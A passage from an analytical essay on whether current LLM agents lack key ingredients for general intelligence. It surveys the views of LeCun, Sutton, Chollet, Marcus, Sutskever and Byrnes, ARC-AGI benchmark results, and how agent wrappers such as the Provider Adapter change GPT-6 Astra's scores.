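‖P(Δ, E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁

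where x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the full clip, E is the encoder, E′ is its second copy, P is the predictor and Δ marks the locations of the hidden blocks. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. An LLM's target is the token that actually came next, and training cannot change it. In a JEPA the encoder helps to produce the target, so it can learn to leave out the grass and keep the ball. That freedom creates a problem of its own. If the encoder gave the same numbers for every clip, the predictor would always be right and the system would have learned nothing. To prevent this collapse, Assran and colleagues make E′ a slowly moving average of earlier versions of E, and do not let training adjust E′ directly.

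Researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to predict the next representation from the current one and the arm's movement. To act, the system encodes a photograph of the goal, samples possible movements and predicts where each would lead. It samples again around the best ones, carries out the first movement of the best plan, looks at the result and repeats. In two laboratories not in the training data, it moved an arm to within 4 cm of a target and picked up and placed objects. For the pick-and-place task, though, people had to do part of the planning by supplying photographs of two intermediate stages.

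Newer JEPAs control robots better. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes one that learns to propose actions as well as predict their effects. Its success rate was 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and 46.2% on long tasks, compared with 10.9%. The gains are large, but the comparison is with other JEPAs, so it doesn't show that an LLM-based robot would do worse. AMI Labs itself had no product or research results when it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. In September its co-founder Michael Rabbat said it was still in a research phase and had no product announcements planned, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*.

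The theory has advanced further than the products. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) asked when a simple JEPA recovers the real variables behind what it sees, such as an object's position and speed. They assume that each variable changes independently, with some random noise, and that its values in two successive views have a correlation of ρ. A faithful representation of the variable also has a correlation of ρ between views. Any part of the representation that depends on the square of the variable has a correlation of only ρ², and any cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, a faithful representation has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855. Training rewards agreement between successive views, so it removes the distortion.

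This guarantee holds only if the variables follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Klindt and colleagues argue that many important variables come close to this because they are sums of many small influences. But some variables, such as whether a door is open or shut, usually take only two values. The data collection method also matters. In a test with a simulated two-jointed arm, the representation captured the joint angles almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.95) when the data covered all positions evenly, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026). When the data came from an arm that was pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. This is a problem because most useful agents spend their time pursuing goals.

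There are two good replies to LeCun. The first is that an LLM also builds abstract representations, in the layers between its input and output, even though it must output a token. The program GPT-6 Astra used to predict the patrols in its maze fits LeCun's definition of a world model, at least for a small world with fixed rules. The second is that, by LeCun's own figures, V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it understands far less. If sensory data were the main thing missing, it should understand more than the child. Children must also be learning more from each hour, which is closer to what Ilya Sutskever says is missing.

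If LeCun is right, LLM agents will keep failing at physical tasks in unfamiliar places, such as tidying a kitchen they have never seen, no matter how well they can describe the steps.

### Sutton: learning from consequences

Richard Sutton thinks intelligence comes from trying things and seeing what happens, whereas developers put an LLM's knowledge in at design time, as The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports. Training on more video would not meet his objection, because a system that watches video does not act. He has also argued that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own output, and so cannot make real discoveries. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a person wrote, whether or not that person was right.

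Simply continuing to train a model after release would not fix this. A network uses the same weights for many skills, so adjusting them for a new task can damage old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Networks that train for a very long time can also lose their ability to learn anything new.

Sutton adds a more general argument, the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so every agent has to rely on approximations and keep updating them. For example, an assistant that can hold detailed knowledge of only 1,000 of a company's million customers will do best if it knows the 1,000 it is dealing with this month and updates that set as the work changes. A model that finished learning last year has to make do with knowledge of the average customer. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed also call synthetic data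 "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and Sutton estimates that LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

Sutton's proposed design is OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. An option is a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop. *The Oak Architecture*, the NeurIPS abstract of his talk, lists five steps that the agent repeats throughout its life. A robot that has found a box with something loose inside might go through them like this.

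1. It constructs a feature, a pattern worth noticing. Here the feature is a rattling sound.
2. It sets itself a subtask based on the feature, which is to make the rattle happen.
3. It learns an option that achieves this, such as shaking the box until it rattles.
4. It learns a model of the option: how long shaking takes, and what state the robot and the box are in afterwards.
5. It plans with that model, for instance by shaking several boxes to find out which ones are empty.

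The agent builds new features from the results, and the cycle starts again at a higher level. The robot sets the subtask itself, which Sutton compares to the way animals and people set themselves problems in play. He told an audience that "in no way are all possible sub-problems built in" (The Tech, 2026). Each weight in OaK also has its own learning rate, which the agent tunes by checking whether past changes have improved its predictions. The agent can therefore make only small changes to settled knowledge while quickly revising whatever has started to change.

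Nobody has built a complete OaK agent. Two abilities it needs, learning continually without forgetting and generating good new features from old ones, were still open research problems in May 2026, according to The Tech. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in 2026 to work on them. They want a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The algorithm resets a network's least useful units so that the network can keep learning, which addresses the loss of learning ability more directly than it addresses forgetting.

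The main reply is that LLMs already learn from consequences during reinforcement learning. Whether a model's code passes a test depends on the program, not on what people have written about similar programs. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, argued afterwards that imitation complements this kind of learning because it gives a model some early successes to reinforce. The big world hypothesis is also a weaker objection to an agent that can keep records. The assistant could look up each customer's record when needed, so its knowledge would be current even though its weights were not. However, a record cannot easily store a skill that nobody can put into words.

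If Sutton is right, an agent with fixed weights would stop improving soon after it starts a job, while a person in the same job keeps getting better for years. Such agents would also discover little in fields where developers have not built a way to check the answers.

### Chollet: a new program for each task

François Chollet thinks LLMs are weak at tasks unlike anything in their training. He has compared an LLM to a store of small programs learned from text. A prompt retrieves some of these and blends them, which works well only when a suitable program is already there. The LLM learned its programs through millions of tiny adjustments to its weights, and it can't repeat that process to learn a new one for a single puzzle.

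He proposes program synthesis, in which the system writes a new program for each task. Suppose a puzzle gives three pairs of coloured grids and the first grid of a fourth pair, and the system must produce the missing grid. It searches for a program that turns the first grid into the second in all three pairs, giving priority to shorter programs because they are less likely to fit by luck. It then runs that program on the first grid of the fourth pair. A correct program works on grids of any size.

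The difficulty is the number of programs to search. With 50 basic operations, there are about 39 trillion programs of eight steps. Chollet would use a neural network to guide the search. If the network narrowed each step to five plausible operations, only 390,625 programs would remain, which a computer can test quickly. He calls part of his research "symbolic descent", a phrase used in the description of a talk listed by Envisioning's *Ghost Writer in the Machine (135)*.

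So far the idea has worked best inside LLM agents. ARC Prize (2025) drew attention to "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and revises it, but added that AGI still needed new ideas. The following year, Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize for ARC Prize's interactive games with a small open-source LLM that writes and runs Python as it plays (ARC Prize, 2026). Then Astra almost completed the games. Chollet had expected that to take about a year, depending on how much developers targeted the test. He said it took about six months, according to a commenter who quoted him in a Hacker News thread with intenex.

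Chollet therefore looks right that programs written for the task at hand help with unfamiliar problems. But he may be wrong that this method requires a different kind of learner, because an ordinary LLM can write the programs and the wrapper can run them. Chollet can answer that the games are still small, and that a developer can prepare a model for a known type of test by generating thousands of similar ones. His definition of intelligence would count that preparation against the model.

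He should therefore expect developers to keep needing large amounts of new training data for each new field. A system that could learn an unfamiliar field from only the examples a human beginner gets would prove him wrong.

### Marcus: explicit symbols

Gary Marcus's criticism is older than LLMs. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that neural networks do not reliably learn rules that apply to every case. One of his examples is a network that learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on numbers ending in 0. A person who understands the task copies 1011 correctly, but the simple networks of the time gave 1010, because the last digit had always been 0 in training. They had learned about each digit separately and had no variable that could stand for any digit.

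A line of computer code does have variables, and applies the same operation to whatever value they hold. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, an approach called neurosymbolic AI, because he thinks neural networks learn well but generalise badly and symbolic systems do the opposite. In particular, he wants systems to keep an explicit model of the world, which records what exists, where it is and what rules it follows. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he claimed support from the fact that leading models did better when they could write and run code. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, a later post about a successful neurosymbolic system built for one purpose, he called the approach a starting point and not a panacea.

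GPT-6 Astra gave Marcus a much better example. While playing ARC Prize's games, it invented and used a compact notation to keep track of them. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction the player is facing. Other notes set out sequences of moves or matched controls to their coordinates. In "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra", Marcus called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic world models. He labelled the post very tentative and said the key question was how robust this ability is. The post is quoted at length by gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, and by other forum members.

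Marcus is right that explicit symbols helped, but whether they were a missing ingredient depends on where they came from. In the runs that produced these notes, the wrapper carried forward whatever Astra wrote and gave it no way to run code. ARC Prize describes the notation as an improvised shorthand, less than a full programming language. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the same network that produces English sentences wrote the notes, read them and worked out what followed. If so, Astra undermines the claim that engineers have to build in a separate symbolic component, because a trained LLM came up with the symbols during the task. OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture, so outsiders can't rule out a hidden component, but nothing in the notes requires one.

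In separate runs, Astra could also write and execute programs, so a symbolic system, the code interpreter, did part of the work. If that counts as neurosymbolic AI, Marcus was right, but the current paradigm already includes this ingredient, so the need for it is no reason to expect a stall.

Scott Alexander had questioned the premise years before, in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. He suggested that people don't have a tidy world model either, only messy patterns of thought that come close to one when they work well. If so, an LLM makes silly mistakes because its patterns are not yet good enough, and more training could improve them.

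One prediction from Marcus's position is still untested on Astra. A network that reads its own notes may misapply a rule that an interpreter would apply the same way every time. He expects Astra to do best where a program can verify the answer and to run into many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

### Sutskever: generalising as well as people do

Ilya Sutskever helped start the era of scaling at OpenAI, and he co-founded and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem. His evidence was that models do better on tests than at work. For example, a model might fix a bug but introduce a second, then bring back the first when the user complains about the second.

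Sutskever explained the gap between models' test scores and their ability by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first, only more so. Developers choose training tasks that resemble the tests, so scores rise faster than the ability the tests are meant to measure.

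Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming efficiently, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, so he infers that people have a better learning method. Part of it may be what reinforcement learning researchers call a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A teenager learning to drive can tell at once that a turn went badly, whereas an agent that gets a single reward at the end of a long task has to work out which of its thousands of steps caused the failure.

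Value functions are an old idea, and Sutskever did not claim that adding one would be enough. He said he had views on how to get human-like generalisation but would not discuss them, so outsiders cannot assess his proposal. He has identified a defect and a reason to think it can be fixed, which is that people already generalise this way.

The best counterargument is that it may not matter if a model needs far more practice than any person, as long as developers can train it on a million kinds of task and copy it everywhere. Astra's efficiency in ARC Prize's games, shown since the interview, also complicates Sutskever's claim, because it suggests that a trained model can learn some new things with very little practice. His comparison still applies to training itself, where no one has shown anything close to human efficiency.

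He would expect the gap between test scores and usefulness to persist, with models making elementary mistakes just outside the areas their developers trained them on. In an earlier conversation with Patel, quoted in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, he said he did not expect LLMs to have disappointing economic value, but that if they did, the most likely explanation would be poor reliability.

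### Byrnes: the brain's learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies neuroscience for its bearing on AI safety, is more specific than Sutskever about where to find a better method. In "Foom and Doom", a pair of essays from June 2025, he argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple, general learning algorithm that AI researchers have not yet discovered. His main evidence is that people developed language, science and industry without a more advanced species to copy. LLMs were trained on the written results of that work, and Byrnes doubts they could have developed these things from nothing.

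Byrnes traces the difference to the way pretraining turns observation into behaviour. Training an LLM on a sentence makes it more likely to write that sentence. In a brain, an observation updates a model of the world, and a separate system of drives and rewards determines what to do with the new knowledge. A child who sees someone touch a hot stove therefore becomes less likely to touch it. LLMs skip the second step and copy human behaviour directly, which gives them a great deal of competence quickly. Byrnes thinks this copying also leaves them dependent on people having worked things out first.

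His remedy is an artificial version of the cortex's algorithm, combined with reinforcement learning and planning. He expects it to need far less computing power than today's largest training runs, and to go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly once someone finds it. No artificial system yet provides evidence for these predictions. The brain shows that such an algorithm exists, but not that it is simple or that engineers could run it with little computing power.

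The brain's example also doesn't prove that other methods fail. Aircraft fly without flapping their wings, and LLMs might reach general capability by a method that evolution never used. A second objection, to Byrnes's argument from history, is that no individual brain invented science. That took billions of people many thousands of years, with each generation learning from the last, and nobody has given a population of LLM agents a comparable chance. The mathematical results that OpenAI reported in 2026, after his essays, count against the strongest version of his claim if the models really went beyond what people had already worked out.

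Byrnes thinks LLMs cannot, for example, write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human intervention. He expects LLMs to keep needing people to set their direction and rescue projects like this one. If agents ran a company for several years with nobody stepping in, that would be strong evidence against him.

### Where the doubters contradict one another

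Some of the predictions in this table are the doubters' own, and others follow from what they say is missing.

| Missing ingredient | Proponent | Failure that should persist |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of abstract representations, learned largely from video | LeCun | Physical tasks in unfamiliar places |
| Continual learning from the agent's own actions | Sutton | Getting better at a job over months and years; discovery where nobody has built a way to check answers |
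| Programs synthesised for each new task | Chollet | Entering a new field without large amounts of new training data |
| Explicit symbolic world models | Marcus | Following rules reliably in open-ended situations |
| Human-like generalisation, by an undisclosed method | Sutskever | Being as useful at work as test scores suggest |
| The learning algorithm of the human cortex | Byrnes | Building up new knowledge or a large enterprise without human direction |

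Sutton and Marcus disagree most sharply. Marcus wants engineers to build in the machinery for handling symbols. Sutton argued against such built-in knowledge in *The Bitter Lesson*, and he thinks LLMs already rely too heavily on human knowledge. A general system with hand-built symbolic machinery would count against Sutton, and one that learned everything from its own experience would count against Marcus.

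LeCun and Sutton disagree about where learning should start. LeCun wants a system to learn mostly by watching and to add a little practice at the end, as V-JEPA 2 did with its 62 hours of robot data. Sutton thinks an agent should learn by acting from the start. The simulated arm illustrates the conflict, because LeCun's method learned worst from data produced by goal-directed behaviour, the kind Sutton's agents would engage in.

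LeCun also disagrees with Chollet and Marcus about what form knowledge should take. A JEPA stores knowledge as long lists of numbers that can change gradually, which works well for representing the movement of a cup. Chollet and Marcus want discrete programs and rules, which suit arithmetic and puzzles. A complete system might need both, in which case none of the three has named the single missing piece.

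Sutton, Sutskever and Byrnes are closer to one another, since all three think people learn in a better way than LLMs do. This makes their views harder to tell apart by watching LLMs fail. If an agent is no better at an office job after six months, all three will have expected it, and we still won't know whose remedy is right.

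## Can language-model agents master tasks they have never seen, and how much of that is the wrapper?

An agent can do well on a task simply because its model practised thousands of similar ones in training. To test whether it can handle something new, researchers need tasks that developers could not have prepared it for. The best-known attempt is ARC Prize's series of three benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3. LLMs did badly on each at first, and the best systems now score above 90% on all three. But on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one wrapper and 99.9% in another, so it is unclear how much of the performance comes from the model.

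### What the benchmarks test

François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 as a set of coloured-grid puzzles like the one used above to illustrate program synthesis. The solver has to get every cell of the missing output grid right. In one published puzzle, the input grids contain green lines on a black background, some of which form closed loops. In the output grids, the cells inside the loops are yellow. Most people see the rule within seconds. A system that learned a shallower pattern, such as "black cells next to green ones turn yellow", would get the open lines wrong.

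The puzzles draw only on abilities that young children already have, such as recognising objects, counting and telling inside from outside, which Chollet calls core knowledge. Solving them takes no language or facts, so having read the internet helps little. Memorising the published puzzles doesn't help much either, because the ones ARC Prize holds back have different rules. Chollet expected LLMs to do badly at any scale, because he thinks they blend old solutions and cannot build new ones. ARC Prize wrote "Scale is not enough" when it introduced the second version in 2025.

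People find the puzzles much easier, though not trivial. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), says that two people who tried the held-back puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes a second version with the same format but harder rules. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle in it, but the average person scored only 60%, as the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* points out. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the puzzles is therefore true of people as a group, but not of a typical person.

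ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. In one public game, ls20, the player moves a small block through a map of walls. The exit opens only when a symbol in the corner of the screen matches the symbol on the exit. Some tiles rotate the player's symbol or change its shape, and every move uses energy. The player is not told any of this. An agent receives the screen as a grid of numbers and a list of available actions, and has to find out what the actions do and what the goal is. Later levels build on what it learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize says the games require exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting goals, and planning.

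The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. For each level it is roughly

score = min(1, (h / a)²)

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A level it never finishes scores zero. A low score can therefore mean that the agent failed or that it succeeded slowly. People lose points this way too. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

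### How the scores rose

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% | |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 (preview) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute | |
| ARC-AGI-1 | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | o3 (medium effort) | 3.0% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Contest winner | 24% | |
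| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's wrapper | 54% | $30 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 0.3% | $5,200 in all |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 in all |
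| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 in all |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 72.56% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, a provider adapter | 100% | |

For the first five years, results on ARC-AGI-1 matched Chollet's prediction. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles, and GPT-4o, after an enormous increase in scale, solved about 5%. Contest entrants did better in 2024 using program synthesis and test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. Test-time training falls outside the current paradigm because the weights change during use. If progress had stopped there, there would have been a strong case for the missing-ingredient view.

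OpenAI's o3, whose weights stayed fixed, then overtook those systems. ARC Prize treated the result as the arrival of reasoning models, and Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, so it was at least familiar with the format. Chollet was right that bigger pretraining runs alone would not be enough, but the solution was more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which are also part of the sufficiency view.

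That success barely carried over to the second version, where a released version of o3 scored only 3.0% on puzzles in the same format. Scores then rose quickly, and ARC Prize attributed much of the progress in 2025 to refinement loops. In December 2025, it reported that the company Poetiq had reached 54% by building such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro, at about 14 times the cost per puzzle of Claude Opus 4.5. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% without Poetiq's wrapper.

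High scores on the grid puzzles are weaker evidence of general capability than they look. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau built a network with about 7 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a large LLM, which scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Another winning entry, CompressARC, scored 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 with no pretraining. Both systems can only solve grid puzzles. A system that solves them may therefore lack nearly every other ability, though failing them probably does show that a system lacks something people have.

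Contest teams continued to improve in 2026. On 4 December, ARC Prize reported that four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had the top score. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest. The winning solutions run offline, so they don't rely on a large company's model. They succeeded by using symbolic reasoning and adapting to each task at test time. This suggests that Chollet's preferred methods work well, even if LLM agents can also succeed without them.

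### One model in two wrappers

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games with two wrappers. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra's developer can set how much reasoning it does before each action. The table gives ARC Prize's results for four of the settings, with costs rounded to the nearest $100.

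| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The wrapper made a 60-point difference at medium effort and a 36-point difference at maximum effort. Extra reasoning seems to make up for some of the lost memory, perhaps because the model can work out the game again at each move. Extra reasoning also lowered the total cost. Astra thought longer before each action but needed fewer actions, so ARC Prize paid for fewer requests.

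With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both wrappers, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster.

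Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored two months earlier. Constantin explains that this is misleading because Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a gain of 55 points with the same wrapper, so the model itself had improved a great deal.

Astra outperformed the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who called this effectively human-level performance on the benchmark. He said Astra was better at exploring unfamiliar environments and learned how to do so more efficiently. ARC Prize did not, however, claim that Astra was AGI.

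### Did the adapter restore memory or add ability?

Bigio and Sanders argued in July that the adapter only gives the model the ordinary memory any player would have. They had watched GPT-5.6 Sol play after it did surprisingly badly, and found two problems with the official wrapper. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the wrapper also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI's models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its products preserve that reasoning. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as many tokens.

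ARC Prize replied that it leaves out each company's special features to compare models fairly, The Decoder reported. That is a good reason to publish the Standard score, but it doesn't make that score the better measure of what Astra can do. The people who set the human baseline could remember their thinking from one move to the next, and nobody knows what they would have scored if they had forgotten it after every action.

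The opposing view is that the adapter does part of what the test is supposed to measure. When ARC Prize previewed the games in 2025, it named memory as one of the abilities they would test. An agent exploring a new game sees many details, and part of learning the game is deciding which to keep. In the Standard harness, Astra has to make that decision itself. With the adapter, it can keep far more of its earlier reasoning, and compaction summarizes the history when it gets too long. Outsiders can't read the preserved reasoning, which ARC Prize calls "opaque", so they can't check exactly what is carried forward.

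The 96.7% score at zero effort complicates the memory explanation. If the model did little or no private reasoning at that effort level, there was little reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain must have come from something else, such as how the adapter handled the history. OpenAI's July post doesn't resolve this, because it reports only a combined score for the two settings. Testing each setting separately would show which matters more.

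Still, the first view fits the evidence better. The adapter contains no information about the games, and OpenAI recommends the same settings to all its customers for other kinds of work, so it is a legitimate general wrapper by the rule Chollet uses for his own benchmark. The result supports a claim about the model and wrapper together, and the sufficiency view is also a claim about that combination. The 62.7% still shows, more narrowly, that when Astra has only its own notes to rely on, it often fails to write down what it will need later.

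### Earlier attempts to build agents from wrappers

The idea that a good wrapper could turn an LLM into a capable agent became popular in the spring of 2023. Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user gave it a goal, and the program repeatedly asked GPT-4 to write down its thoughts, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command. It then ran the command, such as a web search, and returned the result. AutoGPT could also save information for later. Agents now have a very similar basic design, but users soon found that AutoGPT got stuck in loops and rarely finished anything complicated, because GPT-4 was not reliable enough to use the wrapper well.

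By the time of GPT-4o, wrappers had a large effect on which tasks a model could complete. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source agents that used GPT-4o on the same 300 software problems. The best agent solved 147 problems and the five together solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that, with the best wrapper, the model failed to solve 37 problems that were within its ability.

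That conclusion is probably too strong. LLMs choose their words partly at random, so running the same agent five times would also produce a larger combined total than running it once. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the wrappers. It does show that a failure in one wrapper is poor evidence that the model cannot do the task or lacks some necessary ingredient.

### Which parts of a wrapper help?

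Developers often assume that an agent with more parts will be more capable. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested this by switching five parts on and off:

- an instruction to plan;
- access to tools;
- a memory of earlier observations;
- a format for step-by-step reasoning;
- a prompt to check the work after each step.

This gives 2⁵, or 32, combinations. Liu ran all of them on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different articles, and 100 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

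With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the agent that had only tools did best on HotpotQA. It averaged 0.233 over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well an answer's words match the correct one. The agent with all five parts averaged 0.177. On the mathematics problems, the agent with only tools solved 22%, the agent with all five parts solved 24%, and an agent with tools, step-by-step reasoning and self-checking solved 43%. Planning lowered the average score in both tests. Liu suspects no single cause, but a small model may lose track when it has too many instructions to follow.

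The extra parts did less harm with larger models. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, adding self-checking to tools improved the HotpotQA score from 0.369 to 0.441. Using all five parts lowered it to 0.372, though Liu ran this comparison only once and the difference could be chance. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the tested combinations all scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so the extra parts neither helped nor hurt.

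Liu's agents had at most four steps to answer a question, so they had little to remember, and their results don't show that good models don't need memory. An ARC-AGI-3 game can take hundreds of actions, and memory made a difference of at least 36 points there. A wrapper's value depends on whether the task needs what it provides, and the tasks in Liu's study were short and of familiar kinds.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested whether an agent with general tools does as well as one designed for a particular kind of game. This experiment is more relevant because the tasks were unfamiliar and the models were recent. The general agent uses OpenAI's Codex, which can read and write files and run Python programs. Rodionov gave it the same code and instructions for the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, 106 text-based mazes and 89 command-line tasks, and compared four versions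 on the games.

1. The basic general agent has an instruction to continue until it has finished.
2. The stop-and-report agent has an instruction to stop and report when it is unsure. No person reads the report. A script just reminds the agent of its goal and tells it to carry on.
3. The scripted-reset agent is the same, except that a script restarts the level after the game is lost. The first two agents have to do this themselves, following a rule in the game's description.
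4. The specialised agent also leaves restarts to a script. In addition, it sorts its observations by level and attempt, and has to maintain a written description of how the game works.

| Model and effort | Basic | Stop-and-report | Scripted reset | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
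| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

None of these changes told the agent anything new about the games. In the clearest example, the agent already had the rule for when to restart and the means to follow it, but it scored 2 to 11 points higher when a simple script did the restarting. The general agent also had the information and tools to organise its notes as the specialised agent did, but it often failed to use them well. A doubter could reasonably count this against the models, since a competent adult would not normally need a script to remember when to restart.

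The wording of a single instruction also helped outside the games Rodionov used to develop it. Stop-and-report agents did better on the mazes in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. The wording had no consistent effect on the command-line tasks, where the general agents already succeeded 79–87% of the time.

An agent can play an unfamiliar game well and still gain little from practising a closely related one. Before some of the mazes, Rodionov gave the agents seven tutorials with visible maps. The tutorials made GPT-5.5 worse; at high effort, for example, the basic agent's score fell from 50.9% to 46.7%. Sol improved slightly at extra-high effort, from 60.4% to 62.6%, while the effects at maximum effort were mixed.

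The experiment has two main weaknesses. In every row of the table, the better agents also used more computing, so some of their advantage may come from longer reasoning. The specialised version used almost seven times as much computing as the basic one with GPT-5.5 at high effort, and 1.7 times as much with Sol at maximum. The games are also public, so a model could have seen them before. Rodionov hid the games' names to make this less likely to help, and excluded five batches of results in which an agent had tried to search the web.

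### Do wrappers matter less as models improve?

The table seems to show that they do. The specialised agent led the basic one by 26 points with GPT-5.5 at high effort but by only 8 with Sol at maximum effort. However, Sol could not have gained 26 points, because its basic agent was already at 89.6%. A better measure is how much of the distance to a perfect score the specialised wrapper covers. By that measure its value increases:

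| Model and effort | Distance from 100% (basic agent) | Gain from specialised wrapper | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 72.4 points | 25.6 points | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 49.6 points | 20.7 points | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 29.2 points | 21.4 points | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 10.4 points | 8.3 points | 79% |

A stronger model may be better at following the wrapper's procedures. The wrapper would then add less to the total score but still fix most of the remaining mistakes. Raising the score from 90% to 98% makes little difference in a game, but it could decide whether anyone uses the agent for a job where each mistake is expensive.

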